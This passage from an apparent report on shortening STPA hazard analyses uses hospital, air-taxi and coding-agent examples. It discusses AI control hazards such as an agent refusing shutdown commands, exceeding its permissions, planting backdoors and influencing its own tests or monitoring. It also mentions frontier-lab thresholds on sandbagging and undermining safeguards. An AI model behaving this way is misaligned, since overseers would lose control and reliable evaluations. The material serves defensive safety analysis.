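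| Experts' judgement | Very low severity-impact | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 2 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 11 |
| High | 9 | 22 | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| Moderate | 2 | 15 | 46 | 4 | 7 |
| Low | 17 | 28 | 17 | 6 | 22 |
| Very low | 13 | 21 | 10 | 1 | 2 |

The cells of the matrix add up to 317 findings, although El Badaoui and colleagues also give the total as 318. They classed 110, about a third, as high priority. The matrix spreads the findings out, with only 11 in the highest category on both axes. The project's stakeholders found it valuable for communication and early decisions.

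However, the category boundaries depend on the highest scores in the list, so a finding can change category when the team adds or removes others. Ratings on the 0-to-1 scale also depend on the other findings. In a worked example with three findings, the criticality ratings are 3, 2 and 2, and the two findings rated 2 get 0, as if they weren't critical at all. A team that scored a new batch of findings separately couldn't safely compare those scores with the first batch's.

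### Ranking with a fault tree

Some industries already have a model they can use for part of the ranking. *Integrating Fault Tree Analysis with System Theoretic Process Analysis* (Weglian, Riley and Gibson, 2023) connects the unsafe control actions in a digital control system to a fault tree, which shows the combinations of events that lead to the accident. If each event has a probability, the designers can calculate the probability of the accident and see which unsafe control actions contribute most to it.

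In the hospital, a septic patient might go untreated if the model raises no alert and the nurses also miss the signs. If the model misses one septic patient in ten and the nurses miss one in five, both miss one in fifty, assuming their misses are independent. A missed alert would therefore rank below a mistake that by itself leaves one septic patient in thirty untreated. A multiplied score leaves out this kind of information because it treats each finding separately.

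The calculation fails if the nurses have stopped looking because they rely on the model. In that case the two misses tend to happen together, and the true figure could be close to one in ten.

A tree can also be too coarse to rank what STPA finds. At Loviisa, the existing risk model gives one probability for the operator failing to recognise the need for the backup cooling or failing to operate it. Koivisto found that STPA described such errors in more detail, such as an operator following the wrong procedure or drawing water from a tank that is already empty. These errors would all share that one probability unless someone divided it up, and the records needed to do so may not exist. The approach suits a nuclear plant, where the regulator requires a probabilistic assessment anyway, but a hospital or a software company would have to build the tree first.

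### What screening can throw away

In his 2018 master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, *Prioritization Approach for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (PA-STPA)*, Zikrullah added an assessment to every step of STPA so that analysts can score and rank their results. He also added a final step for proposing solutions. He applied the method to a subsea gate box, a piece of seabed equipment, and compared the results with those of ordinary STPA.

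PA-STPA made the analysis more efficient, but it could also screen out high-risk scenarios and leave the system less safe than ordinary STPA would. The size of this effect may depend on the criteria for screening unsafe control actions. Zikrullah also listed the subjective ratings and the choice of formula as weaknesses, and could not resolve all the weaknesses.

Screening unsafe control actions in step 3 is risky because the team discards them before asking what might cause them. For example, the hospital's committee might end a suspension of the model long after the repair. The wards would have gone back to manual checks, so the delay would look harmless and might well score low. If the team dropped the item in step 3, it would lose the chance to learn in step 4 that the extra nurses who do these checks are on a four-week contract, and that nobody does the checks after that.

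Screening scenarios is safer because the team has at least described what it discards. But it saves much less effort, since finding the scenarios is a large part of the work.

The air taxi project shows how a ranking can be used to screen findings. In *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the analysts took only the 110 high-priority actions through step 4. They identified 377 causes and 432 requirements, then reduced the requirements to 124 distinct high-priority ones. Of these, 56 were gaps in existing aviation regulations, policies or procedures, which is a good result for a third of the list.

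Elizebeth and colleagues say they want to put the requirements in a logical order and don't mean to overlook any. But they did no causal analysis of 207 unsafe control actions. At the study's rate of nearly four requirements per action, analyzing these would have produced about 800 more requirements. Perhaps most of those would have been minor or redundant. If nobody has the time or money to go back to those actions, though, ranking them low has much the same practical effect as removing them.

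### Safeguards

A team that screens should at least keep the findings it sets aside. For each one, it can record the ratings, the reasons for them, who gave them, and what would make the team look again. The hospital's entry for the delayed end of a suspension might read "low severity while wards have extra nurses; review if staffing changes". The ward manager who doesn't renew the contracts might then find the entry. Without it, the next team can't tell whether someone considered and rejected the finding or nobody thought of it.

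A low likelihood should never be enough by itself to remove a finding. Kim's first stage meets this condition because it leaves likelihood out. The second doesn't quite meet it, because a scenario with a likelihood of 1 scores a fifth of what it would with a 5, so even a deadly scenario could fall below the cut-off. A simple remedy is to keep every finding with the highest severity, whatever its total score, but this may leave few findings that can be set aside. In Gregorian and Yoo's helicopter analysis, a team following this rule could have considered dropping only 19 of the 67 scenarios.

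The team can also test the screen by taking a random sample of the discarded actions through step 4. A small sample may miss serious scenarios. If five of the 38 actions that Kim and colleagues set aside had serious scenarios, a sample of ten would miss all five about one time in five. But finding even one serious scenario would show the team that its cut-off was too high.

Finally, the team has to rescore its findings when the model changes. Suppose the hospital installs a new version. The dismissal scored 32 partly because staff knew a lot about how physicians responded to the old version's alerts. Staff don't yet know whether the new version's alerts are better or worse, or whether physicians will trust them, so the knowledge rating might rise from 2 to 4, which would double the score to 64. The discarded findings need new scores too, since some may have fallen below the cut-off only because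 staff knew the old version well.

### The missing test on AI

None of these schemes appears to have been tried on a general-purpose AI model. The analyses of such models mostly follow the four standard steps, as Mylius did in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). Rismani and colleagues end their process with a list of safety requirements. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes that analysts have only recently started to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems. The closest cases in El Badaoui and colleagues' review of earlier work are a ranking for connected automated vehicles, which uses a network of probabilities, and an assessment of an autonomous container ship in Japan. Both systems have a narrow job and a physical environment that engineers can describe.

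The ratings might separate the findings less well for a general-purpose model. An agent that runs commands on a computer can do damage in seconds, so many of its unsafe actions would get a 5 for time. If the developers also know little about how a new model will behave, many would get a 5 for knowledge. If every finding got a 5 on both ratings, only severity would determine their order.

The air taxi scheme would have a different problem, because it would tend to rank the coding agent's actions below those of the people supervising it, even where a single command could destroy the company's code. In the coding-agent analysis, the agent sits below both the engineer and the oversight team, so it would get the lowest impact factor, as the pilot did.

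Testing this would take little work, because the coding-agent researchers already wrote scenarios for all 22 of their unsafe control actions. Two teams could score the actions separately and each drop the lowest-scoring third, then compare their choices and check which of the roughly 250 scenarios would be lost with the dropped actions.

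## The case for limiting scope before the analysis

A team can score or screen unsafe control actions only after finding them, and by the time it rates scenarios, it has already done most of the analysis. Scoping narrows the question before the analysis begins, which leaves fewer findings to sort. If the hospital wants to know only why septic patients wait too long for treatment, it doesn't have to rank findings about patients who stay on antibiotics for no reason.

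Every analysis has a scope. In step 1 of STPA, Leveson and Thomas have the stakeholders choose the losses and the analyst set the system boundary. A team that never discusses its scope may inherit one from an old diagram. Choosing the scope deliberately also helps when time is short. Dealing with the hospital's 240 scenarios would take about 60 hours. With only 30 hours, the team could half-finish every hazard or finish one, and the engineers need a finished hazard before they have anything to build.

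### Ways to narrow the question

The broadest way to limit the scope is to exclude some losses. Leveson and Thomas say that management, customers or government regulations may determine which losses count, and they ask analysts to record any they exclude. For the Dutch infant-sepsis model, Rismani and colleagues listed four losses: an infant's death or injury, wasted time, damage to the physician's reputation, and loss of privacy. If a hospital dropped privacy, its analysis would not cover who can read the babies' records. The people who would suffer an excluded loss may also have no part in the decision to exclude it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* counts only the AI company's losses, on the grounds that adding society's would make the analysis too diffuse to produce actionable requirements. That is a fair reason, but somebody else then has to analyse the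 harm to everyone outside the company.

A team can also keep all its losses in scope and analyze only some of the hazards that lead to them, but the hazards it leaves out can still cause the same losses. If a hospital studied only late treatment, a patient could still die from the side effects of antibiotics he didn't need.

The system boundary determines which controllers the team examines. Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries for each of their case studies, around activities such as collecting data, developing the model and using it, because people said they could exercise control there. For a platform that generates images from text, the boundary "use of the demo" was too loose for them to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they narrowed it to making and publishing one kind of output, such as a storyboard for a video. Within that boundary, people can control what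 they type, how the safety filters work and whether to publish the result. Anything beyond the boundary becomes part of the environment, so the team doesn't propose controls for it.

The storyboard also limits the analysis to one deployment. For a general-purpose model, this may be the only way to get a manageable list of contexts. A team can similarly limit the analysis to one group of users or patients, such as premature infants. The number of control actions stays the same, but the team has fewer contexts to consider for each.

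The results may not hold for other deployments, though, so the system has to stay in the one the team analysed. If another ward can start using the sepsis model on its own, excluding that ward from the analysis doesn't prevent the model's use there. Any team that limits its analysis to one deployment needs a constraint like one in the coding-agent analysis, which requires the company to define explicitly which problems it has validated the agent for, and to enforce those limits.

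Another option is to study one phase of the system's life, such as development or daily use. This hides problems that pass from one phase to the next. Rismani and colleagues often found that a model's developers had no feedback loop with the people who had earlier collected its data. The coding-agent researchers had a similar problem when they used FRAM to study a single coding task. They treated the company's rules on permissions and review as fixed, because these hardly change during one task. But a main finding was that such rules can loosen over weeks and months, as exceptions accumulate and staff remove alarms that have never caught anything. To describe this, the researchers had to bring the rules back into the analysis.

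Finally, a team can use less detail. If the hospital keeps "orders treatment" as a single action, its list stays shorter, but the team may overlook the hazard of a wrong dose. The team can easily add detail later by dividing an action or a hazard. Leveson and Thomas say that many analyses never need to divide their hazards.

### Two cuts at the hospital

Suppose the hospital's team has time for about 100 of its 252 possible scenarios.

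The team first tries to shorten the list by loss, keeping L-1, the death or lasting injury of a patient, and dropping L-2, antibiotic resistance. This removes nothing, because H-2, the hazard of unnecessary treatment, can also injure a patient through side effects. The team then selects by hazard instead, keeping only H-1, the hazard that a septic patient waits too long. This removes three unsafe control actions, all about how the physician orders treatment.

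The team next narrows the scope by phase, to an ordinary day on the ward when the model is running and its threshold is fixed. This removes the safety committee's two control actions and the nine unsafe control actions associated with them.

| Scope | Unsafe control actions | Scenarios at 12 each |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 21 | 252 |
| L-1 only | 21 | 252 |
| H-1 only | 18 | 216 |
| An ordinary day only | 12 | 144 |
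| H-1 on an ordinary day | 9 | 108 |

The nine that remain are a sensible place to start. They include the missing alert and the physician who dismisses an alert for a patient with sepsis. But the cut that saved the most work also removed the outdated threshold, which the team had rated more severe than the dismissal when it tried scoring. That problem wouldn't show up in a study of a single day on the ward, because the threshold becomes outdated as the hospital's patients change over months.

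### Starting from the hazards that AI companies name

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius suggests that an AI developer could draw a short list of hazards from its safety framework. The leading AI companies have published frameworks built on if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability. These frameworks concentrate on a few threats that could do enormous damage. Mylius argues that if a company has already identified hazards of particular concern, its safety work should focus on preventing them rather than aim for full coverage.

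The selection takes effect in step 3. The team still needs a detailed control structure and still goes through every control action. But it asks only whether each action could lead to one of the chosen hazards, and it looks for scenarios only where it could. Mylius offers this in reply to the complaint that STPA is too heavy a process for companies in a hurry. He borrows the advice to keep the work "action-focused" from the Nimrod Review, a 2009 report on the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan.

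Step 3 is a good place to limit scope because most of the hazard list's growth comes afterwards. A team that draws the whole control structure can also notice missing feedback, even in parts for which it will never write a scenario.

The suggestion depends on how the companies chose their hazards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared a dozen company policies and found that most describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each explained how they decide what to cover.

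Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes searching a wide range of risks for those that could be severe, and the company has so far chosen four domains. Three concern misuse: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The fourth covers both AI that automates AI research and misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions. For its most serious thresholds, the company traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities a model would need. The company says it chose these domains based on early research and is still looking for others.

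Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only the catastrophic risks that the company prioritises most. Anthropic deals with other concerns through its usage policy, its research on social effects and separate legal documents. The policy has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
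- AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automating research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself

For automated research, Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than the other fields.

OpenAI bases its choice on five explicit criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability's danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* puts capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria into separate "research categories". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five such categories, including models that deliberately underperform and models that undermine safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026)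 said the framework remained its foundation for managing the most serious risks, and published a separate document on legal requirements.

The companies have chosen different risks to cover. Google DeepMind has domains for cyberattacks and manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* reported in September 2025 that Google's framework covered harmful manipulation, including changing people's beliefs when the stakes are high. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation. OpenAI decided in 2025 to handle persuasion outside its framework, through its rules for model behaviour and limits on political campaigning.

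OpenAI's criteria also require a danger to be measurable, so one that nobody can measure stays off the main list however severe it might be. A model that deliberately underperforms is a worrying case because it would also make measurements of its other abilities unreliable.

A summary in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must analyse at least four categories of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for other risks in a structured way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they must do this before major decisions, such as a release or a significant update, and repeat the process until every risk they have identified is acceptable.

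This is a safer way to scope than a fixed list alone, though the code is also narrow in scope. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of the riskiest general-purpose models, not to AI systems, although signatories commit to assessing risks in context. A hospital that built a sepsis tool on such a model would still need its own analysis.

A team has to translate these lists before using them in an STPA, because the thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas a hazard is a state of the whole system. For example, Anthropic's sabotage threshold mentions AI systems that could manipulate the evidence used to assess their safety. As a hazard, this might become "the model influences its own safety tests". The if-then commitments as a whole could become a much broader hazard, that a model's safeguards don't match its abilities. The coding-agent analysis includes a version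 of each hazard, so the two can be compared.

### Testing the cuts on the coding agent

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* links each hazard to the losses it can lead to, and each unsafe control action to the hazards it can lead to. Readers can therefore work out what would have remained under a narrower scope. The counts below use the complete links in the paper's appendix because the main text shortens some of them.

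Limiting the analysis to a single loss would have removed at most one of the 22 unsafe control actions, whichever loss the researchers had chosen. They focus on two of their six losses, the loss of intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure. Intellectual property involves six of the eight hazards, control involves seven, and the two together involve all eight. This matters for Mylius's proposal because, as he describes it, the selection starts in practice with stakeholders asking the team to focus on a particular loss.

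Choosing a hazard can make a large difference, depending on the hazard. H-1 and H-2 here follow the paper's numbering, not the hospital's.

| Hazard | Unsafe control actions kept, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| H-4: safeguards don't match the model's abilities or autonomy | 18 |
| H-2: the agent's output goes into use without effective independent checks | 13 |
| H-1: the agent has more permissions than its task requires | 11 |
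| H-5: the agent gets a problem beyond what the company has validated it for | 11 |
| H-8: the way the company has deployed the agent prevents a safe shutdown or rollback | 6 |
| H-3: only automated tools filter critical monitoring data before a person sees it | 3 |
| H-6: the agent works faster than the oversight team can detect and stop it | 2 |
| H-7: the agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to evaluate it | 1 |

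At about 11 scenarios for each unsafe control action, limiting the analysis to H-4 would leave roughly 200 of the 250 scenarios, and limiting it to H-7 about 11. Scoping shortens the list substantially only when the hazard is specific. H-4 excludes very little because almost any mistake in supervising an agent can count as a mismatch between safeguards and abilities. H-4 is also the hazard closest to the if-then commitments, so a company that scoped its analysis by that central idea of its framework would still have to explain about four-fifths of the unsafe control actions.

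Some of the 18 links between unsafe control actions and H-4 look weak, such as the one for the agent that writes no code. In nine of the 18 actions, someone interferes with an agent too early or when nothing is wrong, or the agent leaves necessary work undone. Removing those nine links would leave H-4 with nine actions.

Short lists also need checking, because with a narrow scope one missing link can hide an important finding. A team that chose H-6 would keep two unsafe control actions: the agent writes code after someone has cancelled the task, and it runs commands that go beyond the task. The team would lose the researchers' main example of how delay can defeat a control, because the researchers didn't link it to H-6. In that example, the oversight team shuts the agent down only after it has produced harmful output.

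H-7 has a different problem. It keeps only one action, the agent writing harmful code, but the researchers' FRAM analysis describes another route to the same hazard. Over months, the agent's ordinary code and documentation become part of the standard people use to judge its later work, so any consistent bias ends up in the tests that should catch it. This can happen without anyone writing anything that looks harmful. STPA probably missed this route because none of the seven control actions in the diagram involves setting evaluation standards or choosing training data. A list can therefore be short because the diagram omits the relevant decisions, even if the hazard is serious and has many causes.

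A team could get more from several specific hazards than from one broad one. The four hazards at the bottom of the table share some unsafe control actions, so together they keep only seven, with about 80 scenarios. The team could also divide H-4 into more specific hazards, as Leveson and Thomas allow, and start with one of them. For example, it could ask only how the company might end up running a new model while its monitoring was still set up for the old one.

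### Hazards that nobody has named

Scoping assumes that someone already knows which hazards matter. People do hazard analysis largely because they don't know this, and a team that looks only at familiar hazards may just confirm what it already believed.

Mylius criticizes AI companies' frameworks for mentioning workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying hazards but describing no systematic method. A team that takes its hazards from such a framework will also miss whatever the workshop missed. These omissions are harder to find than screening mistakes because there are no discarded findings to check. In the gas compression study, by contrast, the team could go back and read the 38 unsafe control actions it had screened out.

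Even a well-chosen scope can become outdated for an AI system. Rismani and colleagues found that retraining, updates and wider use can change what a system does faster than its safeguards adapt. A year after the hospital installs its model, the hazards that matter may have changed.

The best reply is to treat the first scope as a first stage. STPA already lets a team add hazards that later steps uncover, and AI companies also revise their frameworks. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower thresholds for some domains to catch significant risks that may appear before the most severe ones. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023.

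To widen the scope in stages, a team has to record what it left out and what would make it look again. The hospital's record might look like this:

| Left out | Reason | Reopen when |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary treatment (the hospital's H-2) | A pharmacist reviews every antibiotic order within two days | The reviews stop, or antibiotic use rises by a tenth |
| The committee's decisions about the threshold and suspension | The committee plans no changes for six months | The committee changes the threshold, the supplier updates the model, or six months pass |
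| Children | The software can't run the model on the children's ward | The ward asks for it |

The pharmacist's reviews are only a reason to deal with unnecessary treatment later. The treatment can still do harm, and someone should tell her that the team is relying on her reviews. The six-month limit matters because an event can trigger a review only if somebody notices it, and a gradual change in the hospital's patients may go unnoticed.

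The team could also spend a day taking one excluded hazard through step 3 for two or three control actions. If it finds something worse than the problems it is already working on, it should change the scope immediately.

The later stages may never happen, because managers may see little reason to pay for them once the first has produced a few useful controls. The hospital could guard against this by tying each stage to a decision it must make anyway. For instance, it could refuse to use the model on a second ward until the team has analysed the committee's decisions.

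## The case for merging similar scenarios

Scoping and screening shorten a list by leaving something out. People who favour merging think a team can often shorten it without doing so, because many scenarios have the same remedy. At the hospital, passing unacknowledged alerts to someone else works whether the physician has gone home, has a dead pager or has swapped shifts. The team could replace those three scenarios with one entry, "the model raises an alert and no doctor on duty receives it", without making any patient less safe.

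Merging would also help a team that uses Leveson's ranking, because the team can see how much a shared control is worth when all the causes are in one entry.

A team can start with broad scenarios and add detail only where needed, or write out all the detailed scenarios and group them afterwards.

### Starting broad

In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) recommends that the team first write one abstract scenario in each of his four classes for every unsafe control action. The team then looks for solutions, such as a new requirement, an extra source of feedback or a change in responsibilities. It works out the detailed causes only if it hasn't found a solution.

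Thomas again uses the Mars Polar Lander as his example. In one abstract scenario, the touchdown signal correctly shows that the lander is in the air, and the computer shuts the engines down anyway. An analyst doesn't need to know why the computer would do this to propose that the software must never shut down the engines without an active landing signal. Thomas says the real software lacked this requirement, and that its absence contributed to the crash.

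In another abstract scenario, the touchdown signal is wrong. Thomas suggests two broad solutions: the computer could check a second instrument, such as the radar altimeter, or it could ignore touchdown signals shorter than some number of milliseconds, still to be determined. The altimeter would help whatever made the signal wrong. But to choose the number of milliseconds, someone has to know how long the lander's legs vibrate when they unfold, which is the detailed scenario the team hoped to skip. Stopping at the abstract scenario is therefore reasonable when the solution doesn't depend on the cause, but risky when it does.

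The hospital has 21 unsafe control actions, which give 84 abstract scenarios. Suppose broad controls settle half of them and the team finds three detailed causes for each of the others. The list then has 42 abstract entries and 126 detailed ones, a total of 168, compared with 252 if the team had written three detailed causes for all 84. If broad controls settle three-quarters, the total falls to 126. The team also saves the time it would have spent writing detailed causes for the settled scenarios.

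A broad control can look more complete than it is, though. The hospital's rule for passing on alerts probably runs on the same software that sends them. If that software fails, so do the original alert and the backup, and a team that stopped at the abstract scenario may not have recorded this. Before stopping, the team should ask what could make the original action and the new control fail together.

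Thomas also has a rule that prevents some repetition. When a team asks why a controller made a bad decision despite a correct signal, it may find that another signal misled the controller. The team then records only which signal that was, because the reasons it was wrong belong with the scenarios about bad feedback.

He lists 14 applications of the procedure since 2016, in fields including nuclear power, aircraft, cars and online software. He reports that it found catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. He says its advantages include less repetition and shorter documents, but he doesn't compare the number of scenarios with and without it, so it's hard to tell how much shorter the documents get.

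### Grouping 250 scenarios afterwards

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* grouped similar scenarios instead. A language model drafted the roughly 250 detailed scenarios for the coding agent, and a separate instance of the same model then sorted them into general types. The researchers counted about 30 types, although their table lists 35.

These are two of the types, with the unsafe control actions that the table links to them:

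| Type | What goes wrong | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural delay | The controller sees that it must act, but the company's decision procedure takes too long | The engineer shuts the agent down too late, after it has refused several commands; the oversight team doesn't shut down an agent that is producing harmful output; the oversight team shuts it down too late |
| Stale feedback | The information was correct when the controller received it, but the situation has changed since | The engineer shuts the agent down before it is clear that it has stopped responding; the engineer leaves the agent with more permissions than its task requires; the agent doesn't write code when it has a valid instruction |

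The three cases merge well under procedural delay because one rule would improve them all: letting whoever is on duty shut the agent down first and ask for approval afterwards. The rule would also lead to more mistaken shutdowns, and another type in the table is a shutdown that interrupts an operation halfway and leaves the system corrupted. The team would therefore have to analyse the new rule like any other control.

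The case for merging is weaker for stale feedback. The engineer who shuts the agent down too early needs a live status display, the engineer who leaves the permissions too wide needs a prompt when the task changes, and the agent needs to reread its instructions. "Information must be up to date" covers all three, but like the hospital's policy that alerts must be timely, it is too general to be much use. The researchers also link the excess permissions to five hazards and each of the other two cases to only two, so a reviewer who saw only the merged entry couldn't tell that the permissions case deserves most of the attention.

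Cutting the list from 250 entries to 35 is a much larger reduction than Kim and colleagues achieved by screening. At ten minutes per entry, review time would fall from about 42 hours to about 6. But a team can't safely decide on a type without considering each unsafe control action it applies to, and the table contains 93 links between types and unsafe control actions. Checking every link at the same rate would take about 15.5 hours, still less than half the original time.

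### What the grouping lost

The same table shows that some findings may have been lost. The drafts covered all 88 combinations of unsafe control action and class, but only 58 have a type in the grouped table. Only five unsafe control actions have types from all four classes, and all five are about shutting the agent down.

Most people would probably worry first about the agent writing harmful code, which has a single type, over-trust. In over-trust, a controller becomes so confident in what it controls that it stops checking. The controller here is the agent, so this might explain an agent that no longer checks its own work. It wouldn't explain an agent that copies a vulnerability from misleading documentation or plants a backdoor on purpose.

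Two other types look relevant. One is false or fabricated feedback, but the table links it only to failures by the engineer and the oversight team. The other is output that is safe by itself but creates a vulnerability when combined with what is already there. The table links it only to the agent failing to write code, so someone looking up harmful code wouldn't find it.

The drafts probably included several scenarios about harmful code. Those scenarios may have been poor, or the researchers may have listed only the clearest links. A reader can't tell which, because the table traces each type to unsafe control actions and not to the scenarios that went into it.

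The researchers call the clustering of scenarios interpretive and expect that other analysts would reach different results from the same sources. They also advise against treating the types as a complete list, because a language model's help can skew the results.

### Merging the requirements instead

A team can also turn its scenarios into requirements first and then merge the requirements. This is easier in one respect, because a requirement already describes the remedy. In *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025) used an automatic filter to merge duplicates among the 432 requirements from the British air taxi project, which left 202. Each merged requirement keeps its list of causes and unsafe control actions.

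The merging is one part of a larger framework for ranking requirements. Experts rate each requirement on four factors:

- what kind of remedy it is, from a new design that eliminates the cause down to training and signs (40% of the score)
- whether existing regulations already cover it (30%)
- how long it would take to implement (15%)
- how much it would cost (15%)

The framework varies these ratings at random, as the team did earlier when ranking unsafe control actions, and combines the result with the priority of the unsafe control action that the requirement addresses. A cheap, quick design change ranks highest if no regulation covers it and it prevents a serious unsafe control action.

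Some of the results are strange. For example, one requirement limits delays on the radio link between air traffic control and an air taxi, in case clearance arrives late for an aircraft waiting with its battery nearly empty. It is in the lowest of the five priority bands, partly because the experts judged that existing regulations already cover it. If it had been one of several similar requirements, merging them would have kept it from being overlooked, because a merged requirement can take the priority of its most urgent case.

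In another of the published examples, an aerodrome must confirm that the regulator has received every supplementary document it sent. This requirement covers three late decisions by the regulator: approving a flight, setting up temporary airspace and creating a temporary airfield. All three have the same cause, documents lost in the post or by email, and the same remedy, but they have three different priorities, from the highest band to the middle one. Chen and colleagues show all three priorities next to the merged requirement. An average would have hidden that one of them is in the top band.

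A second merger fits less well. It combines two scenarios in which an air traffic controller at an aerodrome gives an aircraft its transponder code too late. In one, the controller is handling too many aircraft at once, and in the other, stress or fatigue keeps the controller from dealing with an emergency. The shared requirement is for workload management tools during peak traffic, which should help with the first scenario. But an emergency can happen on a quiet night, when a tired controller has only one aircraft to look after. The tools would do nothing then, even though the requirement would make the fatigue scenario look solved.

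The filter also seems to miss some duplicates that are worded differently. The published merged requirements have identical wording. Another entry requires a vertiport's partners to check their spam folders for lost messages. Confirming receipt would also address that problem, but the two requirements share no words that would make the overlap obvious.

Chen and colleagues have tried the framework only on air taxis and don't claim that it works everywhere. Merging was also easier here because ranking had already shortened the list.

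### Language models as writers and sorters

Grouping hundreds of scenarios afterwards is attractive mainly because a language model can write and sort them cheaply. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* tested how well a model writes them. The researchers gave GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes from Leveson and Thomas's handbook. They asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, and people familiar with STPA judged the answers:

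| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The result in the second row is less impressive than it looks. The instructions also contained hazards that the handbook uses to illustrate other systems, including a satellite and a nuclear power plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about hazards like these. In one, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful. The researchers defend these marks by arguing that a scenario may lead directly to a hazard without an unsafe control action. That is true, but it doesn't justify including satellite hazards in an analysis of aircraft brakes. If none of the 22 belongs there, only 27 of the 50 scenarios were useful. That would be close to the results of two earlier evaluations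 that the researchers cite. About half of a model's output was correct in one, and less than half in the other.

The test therefore evaluates expert review as much as it evaluates the model. A reviewer who checks whether each of 50 fluent sentences describes something that could happen may forget to check whether it could happen to this system.

The researchers also tested the model on deciding whether a hazard could lead to a loss, a task closer to sorting. Across 75 hazard-loss pairs from five systems, it found every link in the handbook but added others. For a radiation therapy machine, only half of its links matched the handbook's. Some of the extra links were correct, such as one between unnecessary exposure of a bystander and physical injury, which the handbook had omitted. Still, a model that links too readily could also merge scenarios that should stay separate.

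The study didn't measure how many important scenarios the model missed, or how many of the 50 repeated each other. A team would most need these two figures before trusting a model to write a list and then shorten it. The study mentions filtering out duplicates as a challenge for future work.

Having one model write as many scenarios as possible and another group them can add to the experts' work faster than grouping reduces it, even though the final list stays short. If the first model wrote 1,000 scenarios instead of 250, most of the extra ones would probably repeat old causes, and the number of types might barely change. But an expert still has to check the drafts. At two minutes each, 250 drafts take about 8 hours and 1,000 take about 33. A team that skips the check saves that time but doesn't know what its types contain. Grouping also can't recover a scenario that the first model never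 wrote, and two instances of the same model are likely to miss the same things.

### Checks on a merged list

The safest rule is to merge scenarios only if one control would work for all of them, not just because their names are similar. The coding-agent table's "expertise gap" type covers both an engineer who doesn't notice that the agent is doing the task wrongly and an agent that doesn't write the code it should. Training might help the engineer, but the agent may need a different model. In another type, a stored credential lets an agent keep its old access after the engineer has reduced its permissions. Cancelling stored credentials whenever permissions change would fix every such case.

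The hospital could make the same mistake with an entry called "information missing from the record". The entry would cover both a blood pressure that a nurse wrote on paper and a patient who arrives from another hospital without her earlier readings. Bedside monitors would fix the first case, but they can't supply readings from before the patient arrived. The team would easily see this gap if it wrote one line for each case saying what the control would do.

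A merged entry should also keep the links of every scenario in it and take the severity of the worst one. Otherwise a dangerous scenario could drop down the list because the team merged it with harmless ones.

Someone who didn't do the grouping should then take a random sample of the original scenarios and trace each one through its merged entry to an unsafe control action, a hazard and a loss. If 25 of the 250 coding-agent scenarios were in the wrong type, a sample of 30 would miss all of them less than one time in twenty. If only two were in the wrong type, the sample would miss both about three times in four, and one of them could be the most important scenario. The team should therefore trace every scenario that could lead to its worst losses and sample only the rest.

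Finally, the team can draw a grid with a row for each unsafe control action and a column for each of Thomas's four classes, and mark the squares that still have an entry. For the coding agent, this takes perhaps an hour and shows 30 empty squares. Some may be empty for a good reason, but the team would have to check the drafts to find out, starting with the three empty squares in the row for harmful code.

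## What long lists find, and what they cost

Leaving a square in that grid empty, screening out a finding, or putting a hazard outside the scope matters only if it omits something important. Whether to shorten a list depends on what the full analysis would have found and how much work it would have taken. The best evidence comes from aviation, where people have compared STPA's results with what later happened to real aircraft. There is much less evidence on AI.

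### Two aircraft that lost both engines

A jet engine can get stuck at high thrust, which is dangerous when a pilot abandons a take-off and has to stop before the runway ends. Some aircraft therefore have software that detects a stuck engine and shuts it down. The software must never shut down healthy engines in flight.

In 2014, the engine maker Rolls-Royce presented an STPA of one such system. Its engineers had already designed and reviewed the system and spent two years flight-testing it. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports that the analysis still found a potentially catastrophic flaw that could let one cause defeat several safeguards at once. It also found 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and the company had to make several late design changes.

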